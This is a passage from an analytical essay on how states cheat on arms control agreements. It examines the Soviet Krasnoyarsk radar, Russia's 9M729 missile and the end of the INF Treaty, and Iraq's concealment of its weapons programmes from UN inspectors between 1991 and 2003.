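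Moscow also responds to accusations with its own, as it did from 1949 onwards with fabricated claims that the United States was using biological weapons. In June 2026 its Defence Ministry said that newly declassified American documents supported its charge that US-funded laboratories in Ukraine had done military biological work. According to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026), the evidence it cited included a map of laboratories that had studied the germs that cause plague, anthrax and Ebola. Public health laboratories study such germs too, so the map does not establish a breach. A Russian diplomat, Konstantin Vorontsov, repeated the demand for American answers at the UN General Assembly in October 2026, according to RT's *МИД* (2026).

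## The Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile

The United States could watch Soviet and Russian missile programmes fairly closely, unlike germ laboratories. Moscow still broke one missile treaty and, according to Washington, a second, and denied it for years both times. In 1979 the Soviet Union decided to build an early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. It eventually admitted that the radar was illegal and agreed to demolish it. American officials say that in the 2000s Russia began to develop a cruise missile, the 9M729, that the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned. Russia has never admitted that the missile was illegal, and the INF Treaty ended in 2019.

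### Why the Soviet Union built the radar inland

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territories against long-range missiles. A 1974 protocol limited each country to one defended area with at most 100 interceptors. Both governments expected that wider defences would only push the other side to build more missiles. Because large radars take years to build, the treaty's restrictions on them gave each country early notice if the other was preparing a forbidden defence.

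Both countries also needed radars to warn them of an attack. Article VI(b) allowed new ones only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* explains that radars in that position could contribute little to defending the interior. The treaty did not restrict radars that track objects in space, and Moscow later used this exemption as a cover story for the Krasnoyarsk radar.

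The Soviet government approved a new set of early-warning radars in September 1979, according to Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002). One of them, at Yeniseysk near Krasnoyarsk, was meant to monitor the north-eastern approaches, which no existing radar covered. The site was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border, and the radar faced across Soviet territory.

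A lawful radar would have had to be built somewhere like Norilsk, in the far north, where the weather was brutal and there was no infrastructure to support construction. Michael Krepon, an American arms control specialist, recounts the decision in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), drawing on a book by two former Soviet experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov. After much internal debate, Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff tipped the decision towards the cheaper inland site. Savel'yev and Detinov wrote that nobody at the time expected such serious political trouble.

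The high cost of a lawful radar does not excuse this breach. It resembles the lack of capacity that the managerial theory offers as an innocent explanation for violations, but the Soviet Union could have paid more for a lawful radar or done without one. Soviet officials also understood the rule. In an internal note from December 1986, since published by George Washington University, Vitaly Katayev, who worked for the Central Committee, wrote that the radar contradicted Article VI(b) because its antenna faced the wrong way. He added that the Americans had heard many explanations about space tracking and disputed them.

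### The discovery and the Standing Consultative Commission

The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) reported in August that an American satellite had photographed the Krasnoyarsk site on a routine sweep that year. Construction had begun several years earlier. Radars of this type have a receiving antenna 80 metres square and a separate transmitter up to 1.5 kilometres away, so the Soviet Union could disguise the buildings' purpose, but they were too large to hide. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that a Swedish company had issued its own satellite picture of them by April 1987.

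The technical evidence suggested that the radar was built for early warning. Some American analysts feared that it would guide interceptors in a nationwide missile defence, and the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* described it as a possible "battle manager" for much of Soviet Asia. Podvig, however, gives this type of radar a wavelength of 1.5 to 2 metres, far longer than that of the battle-management radar near Moscow. Long waves suit distant warning but track warheads less precisely. When a team from the US Congress visited in September 1987, it also found ordinary windows on most floors and no protection against nuclear blast.

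Even as a warning radar, the Krasnoyarsk station would have added little to Soviet security. The only American missiles that could exploit the north-eastern gap in radar coverage were on submarines in the Pacific, and Podvig considers them a very unlikely weapon for a disarming first strike.

The ABM Treaty had created a forum for such disputes, the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials met in private, normally twice a year. The commission could not issue rulings, but it had settled several earlier doubts. For instance, when the United States suspected the Soviet Union of digging new missile silos, Soviet officials explained that they were building command posts and laid out the parts for American satellites to see.

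The United States raised Krasnoyarsk in the commission in autumn 1983. For years, the Soviet delegates answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The exchanges committed the Soviet Union to an explanation that experts could check, and it was weak because the radar had the same design as known early-warning radars and pointed at the gap in their coverage. But the commission could not force the Soviet Union to give up the radar. It had more success with a smaller dispute in 1987, when the United States noticed parts of dismantled missile-defence radars at Gomel, in Belarus. The Soviet Union let American inspectors examine the parts, which it later destroyed.

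### How the Soviet Union came to admit the breach

The Reagan administration also complained in public. In a January 1984 study, the White House accused the Soviet Union of violating five treaty provisions and of "almost certainly" or "probably" violating four more, according to the press account *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach*. Many Americans distrusted the administration's longer list, but prominent supporters of arms control agreed with the administration about the radar. Paul Warnke, a former chief arms negotiator, told Congress that it was a violation, and Robert McNamara and George Kennan, among others, criticised Moscow in print. Soviet leaders therefore had little reason to expect that even a friendlier American government would accept their claim that the radar was for space tracking.

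Under Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, Moscow first tried to trade the radar for American concessions. In October 1985 it offered to stop building if the United States abandoned early-warning radars in Greenland and Britain. It suspended construction two years later without getting that concession. In July 1988 it offered to dismantle the radar if Washington promised to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported. Gorbachev then proposed turning the site into an international centre for space research.

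Washington refused these trades and still insisted that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar before any strategic weapons treaty, which Gorbachev wanted. In September 1989 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told US Secretary of State James Baker that the Soviet Union had put an early-warning radar at Krasnoyarsk for convenience and to save money, and would dismantle it without conditions. The radar never went into service. In October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", was an open violation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Moscow was still denying its germ weapons programme when he made these admissions.

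Chayes and Chayes treat Krasnoyarsk as a success for jawboning, and the Soviet excuses did fail much as their theory predicts. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout, which gave Moscow something to gain by complying. However, it also withheld another treaty that Gorbachev wanted, and he still held out for four years. The case is better evidence for persuasion backed by a penalty, applied to a leader who wanted better relations, than for persuasion alone.

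### How the 9M729's tests disguised its range

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, with either nuclear or conventional warheads (Reagan Library, 1987). The two sides destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under it. The treaty did not restrict missiles launched from ships or aircraft, which can be almost identical to the banned kind.

This distinction complicated testing because engineers often want to test a naval missile on land before they put it on a ship. The treaty therefore let them fire one from a fixed launcher at a test site. The launcher had to be used only for tests and look different from those for ground-launched missiles, and the missile could not be one intended for use on land.

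Daniel Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, explained in 2018 how Russia had exploited the exception (*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*). He said Russia probably began developing the 9M729 in secret by the mid-2000s and started testing it late in that decade. Russia fired the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which would have been lawful for a naval missile. It then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, which would have been lawful for a short-range ground missile. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. The missile's makers were developing similar but lawful missiles at the same time, which made the tests harder to tell apart.

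If Coats's account is correct, the 9M729 clearly violated the INF Treaty, even though Russia had technically never fired a mobile ground-launched missile to a forbidden distance, as The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) points out. The treaty measures a cruise missile's range by how far it can fly before its fuel runs out, not by how far it flies in a test. The hard part was proving that both launchers had fired the same missile. The Diplomat suggests that this would have required advanced methods, such as intercepting the data that a missile transmits in flight.

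On-site inspections could not help, because the parties' right to them had expired. The treaty had allowed up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, then 15, then 10, until they ended in 2001, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. They had also covered only listed sites.

### From suspicion to the end of the INF Treaty

The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that American agencies noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008. The Obama administration began telling members of Congress in late 2011, raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of violating the treaty in July 2014. That first accusation did not identify the missile or include evidence. According to The Diplomat, Washington probably said so little to protect intelligence sources. By the time Coats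 described the tests in November 2018, Russia had long since finished them and had armed several battalions with the missile.

Russia denied any violation. Coats says it also demanded more information to find out how the United States had detected the missile. Russia acknowledged that the missile existed only after Washington published its Russian designation in late 2017, and then maintained that the missile's range was legal. The Drive's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims* (2018) reports that Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov accused the Americans of inventing the charge to learn more about Russian missiles. Russia also claimed that the Mk-41 launchers at an American missile-defence base in Romania could fire forbidden cruise missiles.

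The INF Treaty's counterpart to the Standing Consultative Commission was the Special Verification Commission, which had to meet if either side asked. The Reagan administration had agreed to it even though Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger had dismissed the older body as useless. The Special Verification Commission met over the 9M729 in November 2016 and December 2017, without result. By then the United States had given Russia the names of companies that made the missile and the coordinates of its tests, so the talks did not fail for lack of information.

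In December 2017 the Trump administration added economic measures against organisations involved in making the missile and began research on a comparable American one. It promised to stop both if Russia complied. In October 2018, however, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russia's violation and the fact that China had never joined. The second reason weakened the pressure on Moscow, because it would have remained even if Russia had complied.

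At a last meeting in January 2019, Russia offered to display the 9M729 and show that it could not fly a forbidden distance, if the United States showed that the American launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and the supporting equipment. The American negotiator, Andrea Thompson, said that an inspection could not confirm how far the missile flew. Russia displayed the missile's canister anyway, but NATO governments did not attend. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February, Russia suspended its participation the same day, and the treaty ended six months later.

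### Why the outcomes differed

| | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the project | Government approval in 1979 | Probably by the mid-2000s |
| First American suspicion | 1983 | 2008 |
| First American approach to Moscow | Autumn 1983 | 2013 |
| First official public charge | January 1984 | July 2014 |
| State of the project when the dispute ended | Unfinished | Deployed |

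The radar's location and direction were enough to make it illegal, and a satellite could photograph both. The missile was illegal because of its range, which no photograph could show. The United States could therefore accuse the Soviet Union within months and let others check the charge, but it took six years to accuse Russia over the missile and then asked the public to trust secret evidence. The delay also made it harder for Russia to comply, because Putin would have had to destroy a working weapon, whereas Gorbachev gave up an unfinished building.

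The missile was also more useful than the radar. Ground launchers are mobile and fairly easy to hide, and Coats described the missiles as relatively cheap and a threat to most of Europe. But Russia could already hit the same targets with missiles launched from ships and aircraft, and James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, said in 2017 that the new missile gave Russia no "significant military advantage".

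Moscow's attitude to the two treaties probably mattered most. The Soviet Union wanted the ABM Treaty to survive because it restrained Reagan's plans for missile defences in space, and it tried several times to trade the radar for an American promise to keep to the treaty. But Russian officials had raised the possibility in 2005 of leaving the INF Treaty and questioned its future again in 2007, according to Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*. Krepon suspects that the General Staff had always resented Gorbachev's concessions and wanted to reverse them, though he calls this speculation.

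Russia could have left lawfully on six months' notice, but that would have freed the United States to build such missiles too. Coats believed Moscow wanted to keep the Americans bound while it built its own force. If he was right, an American threat to leave the treaty should have put some pressure on Moscow, but Washington carried out that threat only after Russia had deployed the missile. By leaving, the United States freed itself from a limit Russia was violating, but it also gave up its legal basis for demanding that Russia destroy the missile.

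### What the two governments still dispute

The two governments now agree that Krasnoyarsk broke the ABM Treaty, but they still disagree about the range of the 9M729, which Ryabkov called an upgraded missile for the short-range Iskander-M system. He said it had flown less than 480 kilometres in a maximum-range test in September 2017. Russian officers added that it was longer than its predecessor only because it carried a bigger warhead and guidance system.

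The war in Ukraine has produced new evidence against the Russian account. *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (Reuters, 2025) cites Ukrainian officials who said that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August 2025, and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres on 5 October. Reuters also reviewed pictures of fragments marked 9M729 from a village more than 600 kilometres from Russian territory. Jeffrey Lewis, an American missile expert, said the debris was consistent with what he expected of the missile. The flight distance comes from one side in the war, and Russia could have modified the missile since 2019, but the debris makes it much harder to believe that the 9M729 was a short-range weapon.

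The dispute over the launchers in Romania is also unresolved. The United States called Russia's counter-charges false but turned down the exchange in which it would have demonstrated what the launchers could do.

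## Iraq's concealment of its weapons programmes, 1991 to 2003

UN inspectors in Iraq could demand to see inside almost any building in the country, a power that American officials lacked in their dispute with Russia over the 9M729. Even so, Iraq hid a biological weapons programme from them for four years after the 1991 Gulf War. It secretly destroyed most of its forbidden weapons in 1991 but kept too few records to prove it, and it went on obstructing the inspectors even when it had little left to hide. In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, saying they had to remove weapons that in fact no longer existed.

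The evidence on Iraqi thinking is unusually good. President Saddam Hussein taped many meetings with his advisers, and coalition forces captured the recordings in 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which the American government set up to look for the weapons, also questioned Saddam and his ministers in custody. Its 2004 report is known as the Duelfer report, after the group's director, Charles Duelfer. Scholars can therefore compare what Iraqi leaders told inspectors with what they told one another. Nobody can yet do this for the Soviet Union's decision to expand its germ weapons programme.

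### What Iraq hid before 1991

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969 and put its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, under IAEA safeguards. Soon after becoming president in 1979, Saddam ordered scientists there to explore nuclear weapons. Israel bombed the French-built Osirak reactor at the site in June 1981. The attack made Saddam more determined, according to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, the Iraq chapter of Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025). He decided to give the programme more resources and told his scientists to avoid foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies.

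Iraq then tried several ways of enriching uranium, or raising the share of the isotope that can fuel a bomb. It made the most progress with electromagnetic separation, an old method that uses very large magnets, and first separated isotopes this way in January 1986. In 1987 it formed a group at Tuwaitha to build a bomb. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of its military industry, ordered a crash effort to finish a bomb within six months. The scientists planned to use highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards.

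IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha regularly during these years and confirmed that the declared fuel was in place. Iraq was also secretly researching enrichment at the site, in buildings that it had not declared and the inspectors did not enter.

Intelligence agencies did little better. Israel first heard of the secret enrichment work in 1989. Pollack recalls in *Spies, Lies, and Weapons* that when he was a young CIA analyst, the agency's technical experts thought Saddam was much further from a bomb than he turned out to be. Two historians of the programme, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer and Gudrun Harrer, think Iraq would probably have had nuclear weapons in the 1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

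A clean record at declared sites was therefore no evidence about the rest of the country. The crash effort also showed that Iraq could have seized even the declared fuel between inspections. The IAEA later sought wider access to undeclared activities, notably through the Additional Protocol.

Iraq's nuclear work broke a treaty that the country had ratified, but Iraq had only signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, and the convention that bans the possession of chemical weapons did not yet exist. Iraq had, however, broken the 1925 Geneva Protocol by using chemical weapons in its war with Iran. After April 1991 a single set of rules covered all these weapons.

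### Resolution 687 and the price of disarmament

An American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in February 1991. On 3 April, UN Security Council *Resolution 687* set the terms of a formal ceasefire. Under international supervision, Iraq had to give up all its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, the factories and laboratories used to develop and make them, and any material usable in nuclear weapons. It had fifteen days to declare what it held and where.

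The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with the chemical, biological and missile programmes. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear work with UNSCOM's help. The inspectors were to start from Iraq's declarations, but the resolution also let UNSCOM name other sites for inspection. UNSCOM did not need a vote or a complaint from another government to do so, as a challenge inspection under an ordinary treaty might. Governments lent UNSCOM experts, aircraft and intelligence.

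In return, Iraq could hope for an end to the trade embargo that the Council had imposed when Iraq invaded Kuwait. The embargo hurt badly because Iraq had imported about 70 percent of its food, medicine and farm chemicals before the war. Paragraph 22 of the resolution would end the ban on buying Iraqi goods, above all oil, once the Council had approved a compensation scheme for the victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. A different paragraph covered the ban on most sales to Iraq, which the Council would review every sixty days in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices", a much vaguer test.

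Lifting the oil embargo under paragraph 22 also required a Council vote, so a permanent member could veto it even after Iraq had disarmed. The United States was the most likely to do so. To expect the embargo to end, Iraq therefore had to trust American goodwill as well as the text.

The Council's timetable encouraged Iraqi leaders to think the process would be short. The Council asked for a disarmament plan within 45 days and wanted Iraq to hand over its weapons within 45 days of the plan's approval. Iraq accepted, but it had just lost a war and had not negotiated the terms. Chayes and Chayes expect states to keep treaties partly because they have shaped the text to suit their interests, and Iraq lacked that reason to comply.

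### False declarations and secret destruction

In its first declarations, in April 1991, Iraq acknowledged part of its chemical arsenal and some of its missiles but denied having biological weapons or a nuclear weapons programme. Kamel had persuaded Saddam that Iraq should declare only what the UN and the IAEA already knew about, and he told Jafar Dhia Jafar, the scientist preparing the nuclear declaration, to do the same. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, feared that admitting to forbidden weapons would give the United States a pretext to attack.

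Saddam may also have meant to resume the work. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran Iraq's research on enriching uranium with centrifuges, recalled that Saddam ordered the programme to restart right after the war and that staff brought equipment out of hiding. Pauly thinks the renewed threat of force in Resolution 687 soon changed Saddam's mind. The Iraq Survey Group found that he was at first confident Iraq could get through the inspections without cooperating fully.

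Inspectors disproved Iraq's account of its nuclear work within three months. In June 1991 a team led by David Kay, an American inspector, went looking for the giant magnets from Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment programme. Iraqi guards kept the team out of one military site while crews drove the equipment away. On 28 June the inspectors caught up with the trucks at another site, near Falluja, and photographed their loads while Iraqi soldiers fired shots into the air. In early July Iraq admitted that it had secretly enriched uranium but still denied that it had wanted a bomb. In September inspectors found bomb design papers in Baghdad. Iraqi officials would not let them leave with the papers, and the inspectors spent four days in a car park before Iraq gave way.

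In the summer of 1991, while inspectors were uncovering the nuclear programme, Iraqi units secretly destroyed most of the chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles that Iraq had failed to declare. They also destroyed many of the records, since papers about the destruction would have proved that the weapons had existed. A later CIA assessment, quoted by Pauly, describes the aim as making Iraq's false claims "correct in a legalistic sense". The destruction itself breached Resolution 687, which required international supervision, and it left Iraq without the proof it later needed that the weapons were gone.

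Iraq continued its cover-ups after the weapons were gone. To hide the purpose of a centrifuge laboratory at Rashdiya, Obeidi's staff stripped the building to its frame, removed the topsoil around it and built a copy without traces of enriched uranium. Officials also hid papers on missile fuel because they showed that Iraq had made an ingredient itself before the war. Obeidi first thought the cover-ups were meant to preserve the nuclear programme for later. By 1993 he had concluded that inspectors had dismantled so much of it that the deception was mainly a reaction to foreign pressure.

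Iraq usually admitted things only when inspectors presented evidence, a pattern American officials called "cheat and retreat". It acknowledged its plans for a centrifuge plant at Al-Furat in this way, and later the existence of Al-Atheer, a nuclear weapons research centre. Kay's team told the Iraqis to give better answers about Al-Atheer's purpose or lose its eight buildings. Saddam let the inspectors destroy them.

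Pauly suggests that a government that fears punishment for every new revelation has less to lose by admitting what its accusers can already prove, so showing it the evidence can work better than adding to the threats. This fits the Iraqi record well. Sharing evidence did not work with Russia over the 9M729 missile, but unlike Iraq, Russia had no inspectors on its territory and was not under a UN embargo.

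### How trade records exposed the biological programme

The biological programme survived the longest. Iraq said in 1991 that it had done only a little biological research, but it had made large amounts of anthrax bacteria and other agents at Al Hakam, a plant south-west of Baghdad, and had loaded some into bombs and missile warheads. It told inspectors that the plant made animal feed and a biological pesticide. UNSCOM had no defector or captured document to prove otherwise, and the equipment could serve either civilian or military purposes.

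Iraq was hiding its past programmes, but Saddam also wanted to keep the means to rebuild his arsenal, according to *Regime Strategic Intent*, the opening part of the Duelfer report's key findings. The findings on biological weapons add that Iraq greatly expanded the Al Hakam plant between 1992 and 1994. In August 1991, Saddam had complained to his advisers that he had given the Americans everything and had not received even "a piece of bread" in return. His complaint about sanctions was fair, but he had kept the biological programme.

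UNSCOM made its breakthrough by asking foreign companies what they had sold to Iraq. Their records showed that Iraq had bought nearly 39 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients laboratories use to grow bacteria, mostly in 1988. Iraqi hospitals needed only a tiny fraction of that amount to diagnose infections. Iraq could not document what had happened to about 17 tonnes. It said that it had sent the material to provincial hospitals and that rioters had destroyed it after the war. The explanation was hard to believe, and UNSCOM reported its suspicions to the Security Council in April 1995.

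Inspectors can find evidence of hidden production without finding the site by adding up what a state has imported and made, subtracting what it can show it has used or destroyed, and asking about the remainder. The result is only as reliable as the records, and in this case Iraq's suppliers held the best ones, beyond Iraq's control. The calculation could show that Iraq was probably hiding large-scale production, but not how much it had made or whether it had filled any weapons.

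At a taped meeting of Saddam's circle in May 1995, Aziz argued for admitting that Iraq had once had a biological programme. He said France and Russia wanted to ease the sanctions but could not defend Iraq while such a large gap remained in its account. Kamel warned that after the biological programme the inspectors would move on to the missiles and then to the nuclear work. He also said that some nuclear activities were still undeclared, and advised against revealing that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons. In July Iraq roughly followed his advice, admitting that it had produced the agents but denying that it had weaponised them.

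### Hussein Kamel's defection

On 7 August 1995 Kamel fled to Jordan. Within days he was telling UN inspectors and American intelligence officers about the biological warheads Iraq had made in 1990, the crash effort to build a nuclear bomb and a network that bought forbidden goods in Europe. Even Iraq's top leaders did not know how much he could reveal. By 14 August Husam Amin, who headed the Iraqi office that dealt with the inspectors, had listed everything Kamel knew, marking what Iraq had and had not declared.

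Iraq then admitted to all of it and blamed Kamel for the concealment. To support this story, officials locked boxes of papers, microfiches, computer disks and videotapes in a henhouse on a chicken farm that Kamel owned. On 18 August a member of Saddam's security service hinted that the inspectors should look there. The documents were real, although Iraq had staged their discovery. In a 2004 review quoted in Pauly's chapter, the CIA concluded that the handover was a genuine attempt to disclose the truth while saving face, and that Iraq's major concealment operations ended in 1995.

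Kamel also told the inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of all Iraq's forbidden weapons. This was close to the truth, but it drew far less attention than his revelations about what Iraq had hidden. He returned to Iraq in February 1996 after being promised a pardon, and members of his clan killed him within days.

UNSCOM had used trade records to force Iraq to admit biological production a month before Kamel defected. Kamel disclosed the weapons and many of the details, and the inspectors could make good use of his account because they already had files to check it against. Even so, American officials later cited his defection as evidence that inspections did not work, and Vice President Dick Cheney said that defectors often revealed more than inspectors did.

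### From the defection to the invasion

Iraq's admissions made UNSCOM more suspicious. The inspectors reasoned that somebody must have organised four years of concealment on this scale and might still be doing it. From 1996 they investigated the concealment system as well as the weapons, which led them to the offices of Saddam's security services, his bodyguards' bases and his palaces. Iraq often delayed them or kept them out. The Security Council condemned one refusal in Resolution 1060 of June 1996, reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*. That year the Council also approved permanent monitoring of Iraq's trade in sensitive goods, and UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam.

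On 5 August 1998 Iraq announced that it would stop cooperating with the inspectors. It backed down in November under threat of attack, then obstructed them again. The inspectors left on 16 December, and American and British aircraft and missiles attacked Iraq for four days. UNSCOM carried out no more inspections in Iraq, and in 1999 the Security Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix.

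UNMOVIC entered Iraq only in November 2002, after the Council had threatened "serious consequences" and American forces had begun to gather nearby. On 7 December Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages that denied having any current programmes, according to the National Security Archive. Most of it repeated old information. Blix found the Iraqis almost frantic in their search for evidence and witnesses. In February 2003 UN experts judged that Iraq's Al Samoud II missile could fly farther than 150 kilometres, and Iraq then began destroying its stock. Inspectors were still supervising the destruction when the UN withdrew them just before the invasion.

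### What the Iraq Survey Group found

Duelfer's *Finding the Truth* recounts that the Iraq Survey Group worked from May 2003 to September 2004. Duelfer had been deputy chairman of UNSCOM, so he knew many of the Iraqi officials his staff questioned. The Duelfer report confirmed most of what Iraq had said in 2002 about its weapons.

| Programme | When it ended | Position in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 1991 | No concerted effort to restart it; ability to do so had decayed |
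| Chemical | Undeclared stockpile destroyed in 1991 | No credible sign of new production; a few old munitions remained |
| Biological | Weapons apparently destroyed in 1991 and 1992; programme abandoned around 1995 | No sign of a new military programme |
| Long-range missiles | No Scud-type missiles kept after 1991 | Some missiles over the limit; designs for ranges of up to 1,000 km |

Iraq was not fully compliant. From 1998 it sped up its missile work, imported hundreds of engines and designed missiles with several times the permitted range, though it never produced them. It also never told the UN about small laboratories where its intelligence service tested poisons. American forces kept finding old chemical munitions after the Duelfer report appeared, and had found nearly 5,000 by 2011. These dated from the 1980s and were not the active arsenal that the US government had described, but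 finding them took years even though American forces occupied the country.

The group also concluded that Saddam meant to revive his weapons programmes, especially missiles and chemical weapons, once sanctions ended. It thought he saw Iran as the main threat and believed chemical weapons had saved Iraq in the 1980s. This finding is less certain than the findings about the weapons themselves. The group found no written plan and no staff assigned to the task, and it inferred Saddam's intentions largely from how his subordinates had understood his occasional remarks. Many of those men were in custody and feared prosecution, which gave them a reason to blame everything on Saddam.

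### Why Iraq went on obstructing

After the invasion, many analysts thought Saddam had resisted full inspections, despite having almost nothing to hide, because he wanted Iran, Israel and his enemies at home to fear that he still had chemical or biological weapons. This explanation is known as deterrence by doubt. The Iraq Survey Group took this view, and Saddam supported it in custody when he said that full inspections would have exposed Iraq's weakness to Iran.

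The tapes give little support to the idea that Saddam was bluffing to keep Iran unsure whether Iraq had disarmed, and Pauly found no new evidence for it in them. Shortly before the break with UNSCOM in 1998, Saddam worried that his own advisers might think Iraq still had hidden weapons, and told them, "We have nothing; not even one screw." He could have kept a bluff from his advisers too, but Iraq was also telling the world that it had disarmed and lobbying hard to get that claim accepted. Saddam may well have been glad that Iran was unsure, but only the statements he and his officials made after their capture point clearly to a plan to accept years of sanctions in order to keep it unsure.

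Saddam's fear for his own safety explains the blocked inspections of the late 1990s much better. The Special Security Organization, which guarded him, had also helped to hide weapons material, so inspectors investigating the concealment had to study the people and places that protected him. He had good reason to worry about who would learn what they found. The CIA supported a failed coup in 1996, and American officials later acknowledged that they had collected intelligence through UNSCOM. When American and British forces attacked Iraq in December 1998, their targets included the headquarters and barracks of his security forces. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) likewise concludes that Iraq resisted the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them against the regime.

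The timing fits this explanation, since the quarrels over security sites grew after 1995, when Iraq's major concealment operations had ended. Iraq's behaviour in 2002 also fits, when Saddam let UNMOVIC into his palaces because an invasion had become the greater danger. But personal security does not explain why Iraq lied about growth media or destroyed its records in 1991.

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) argues that Iraqi leaders faced the same dilemma throughout the period over how much to reveal. Each new admission made the lifting of sanctions less likely, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. An honest account in 1995 also meant admitting that the accounts of 1991 to 1994 had been false. In a seminar on the months before the invasion, Braut-Hegghammer argued that the dilemma still shaped what Iraq disclosed, because any new admission of past deceit would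 have strengthened the case for war.

Her work also challenges the common picture of Saddam as a dictator whose officials did exactly as he wished. He depended on scientists, officers and security men who had their own interests and secrets. Even when he authorised disclosure, some feared that a new admission would anger him. Loyalty had meant concealment for years, so officials ordered to cooperate could not be sure that he meant it, and the safest course was often to reveal nothing new.

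The Duelfer report describes two cases in which scientists who had worked on uranium enrichment kept documents and technology, apparently on their own initiative, because they expected the work to resume. Another official kept starter cultures for biological weapons until 2003. Staff of the former biological programme kept giving the UN information they knew to be false until the invasion, and corrected it only several months after the war. An inspector who found any of this would naturally have suspected a government plan. Some of it may have been due to disobedience or fear, but that is hard to distinguish from obedience to an unwritten order.

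Pauly's chapter puts more of the blame on the countries applying the pressure. A threat works only if the target believes that compliance will spare it, but steps that make the threat more believable can also make the target doubt the promise of relief. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma. On the tapes, Saddam and his advisers take American power seriously but increasingly doubt that anything they do will end the sanctions.

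Iraq tried several times to get sanctions lifted. In November 1993 it accepted long-term monitoring, which it had rejected for two years as an insult to its sovereignty, hoping that the Security Council would lift the embargo at once, but the Council kept it in place. In October 1994 Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait, hoping to trade their withdrawal for an end to sanctions, but the United States held the coalition together and he pulled them back. After Iraq's admissions in 1995 led to still more questions, he told his advisers that sanctions would continue whether or not Iraq allowed inspections.

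American statements confirmed Iraqi leaders' suspicion that disarmament alone would not satisfy Washington. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the idea that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on forbidden weapons, although paragraph 22 of Resolution 687 promised that the ban on Iraqi exports would end in that case. In October 1998 Congress declared that American policy was to remove Saddam's government. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, later said that his strategy needed a credible prospect of sanctions relief. American leaders could not politically offer this, and Clinton's aides had reason to fear Congress.

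This is strong evidence for 1996 to 1998, because the doubts appear in private conversations just as Iraq was deciding to stop cooperating. It is weaker for the early 1990s, when Iraq was expanding Al Hakam and governments were right to refuse to certify its disarmament. Pauly also concedes that his theory does not explain why Saddam let inspectors return in 2002, when he had even less reason to expect mercy.

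Iraq's finances changed as well as Saddam's expectations. From late 1996 the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine, and Iraqi officials corrupted it for profit. Trade agreements with other governments brought in much more. Together with smuggling, these sources earned Iraq about $11 billion outside UN control by 2003. The Duelfer report judges that by the end of 1999 Iraq was close to escaping the embargo in practice. Cooperation therefore became less attractive partly because Saddam was finding a way to escape the embargo without it. The tapes are better evidence of his frustration in 1998 than of how he weighed it against this growing income.

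These explanations fit different periods. Until 1995, Iraq was hiding a real biological weapons capability as well as its past programmes. After that, the dispute over inspectors' access was mostly about Saddam's security and his belief that cooperation would not be rewarded. By 2002 he was cooperating much more, but his officials could not supply the missing proof that Iraq had disarmed, and some were still afraid to tell the truth.

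### Why the truth was no longer believable

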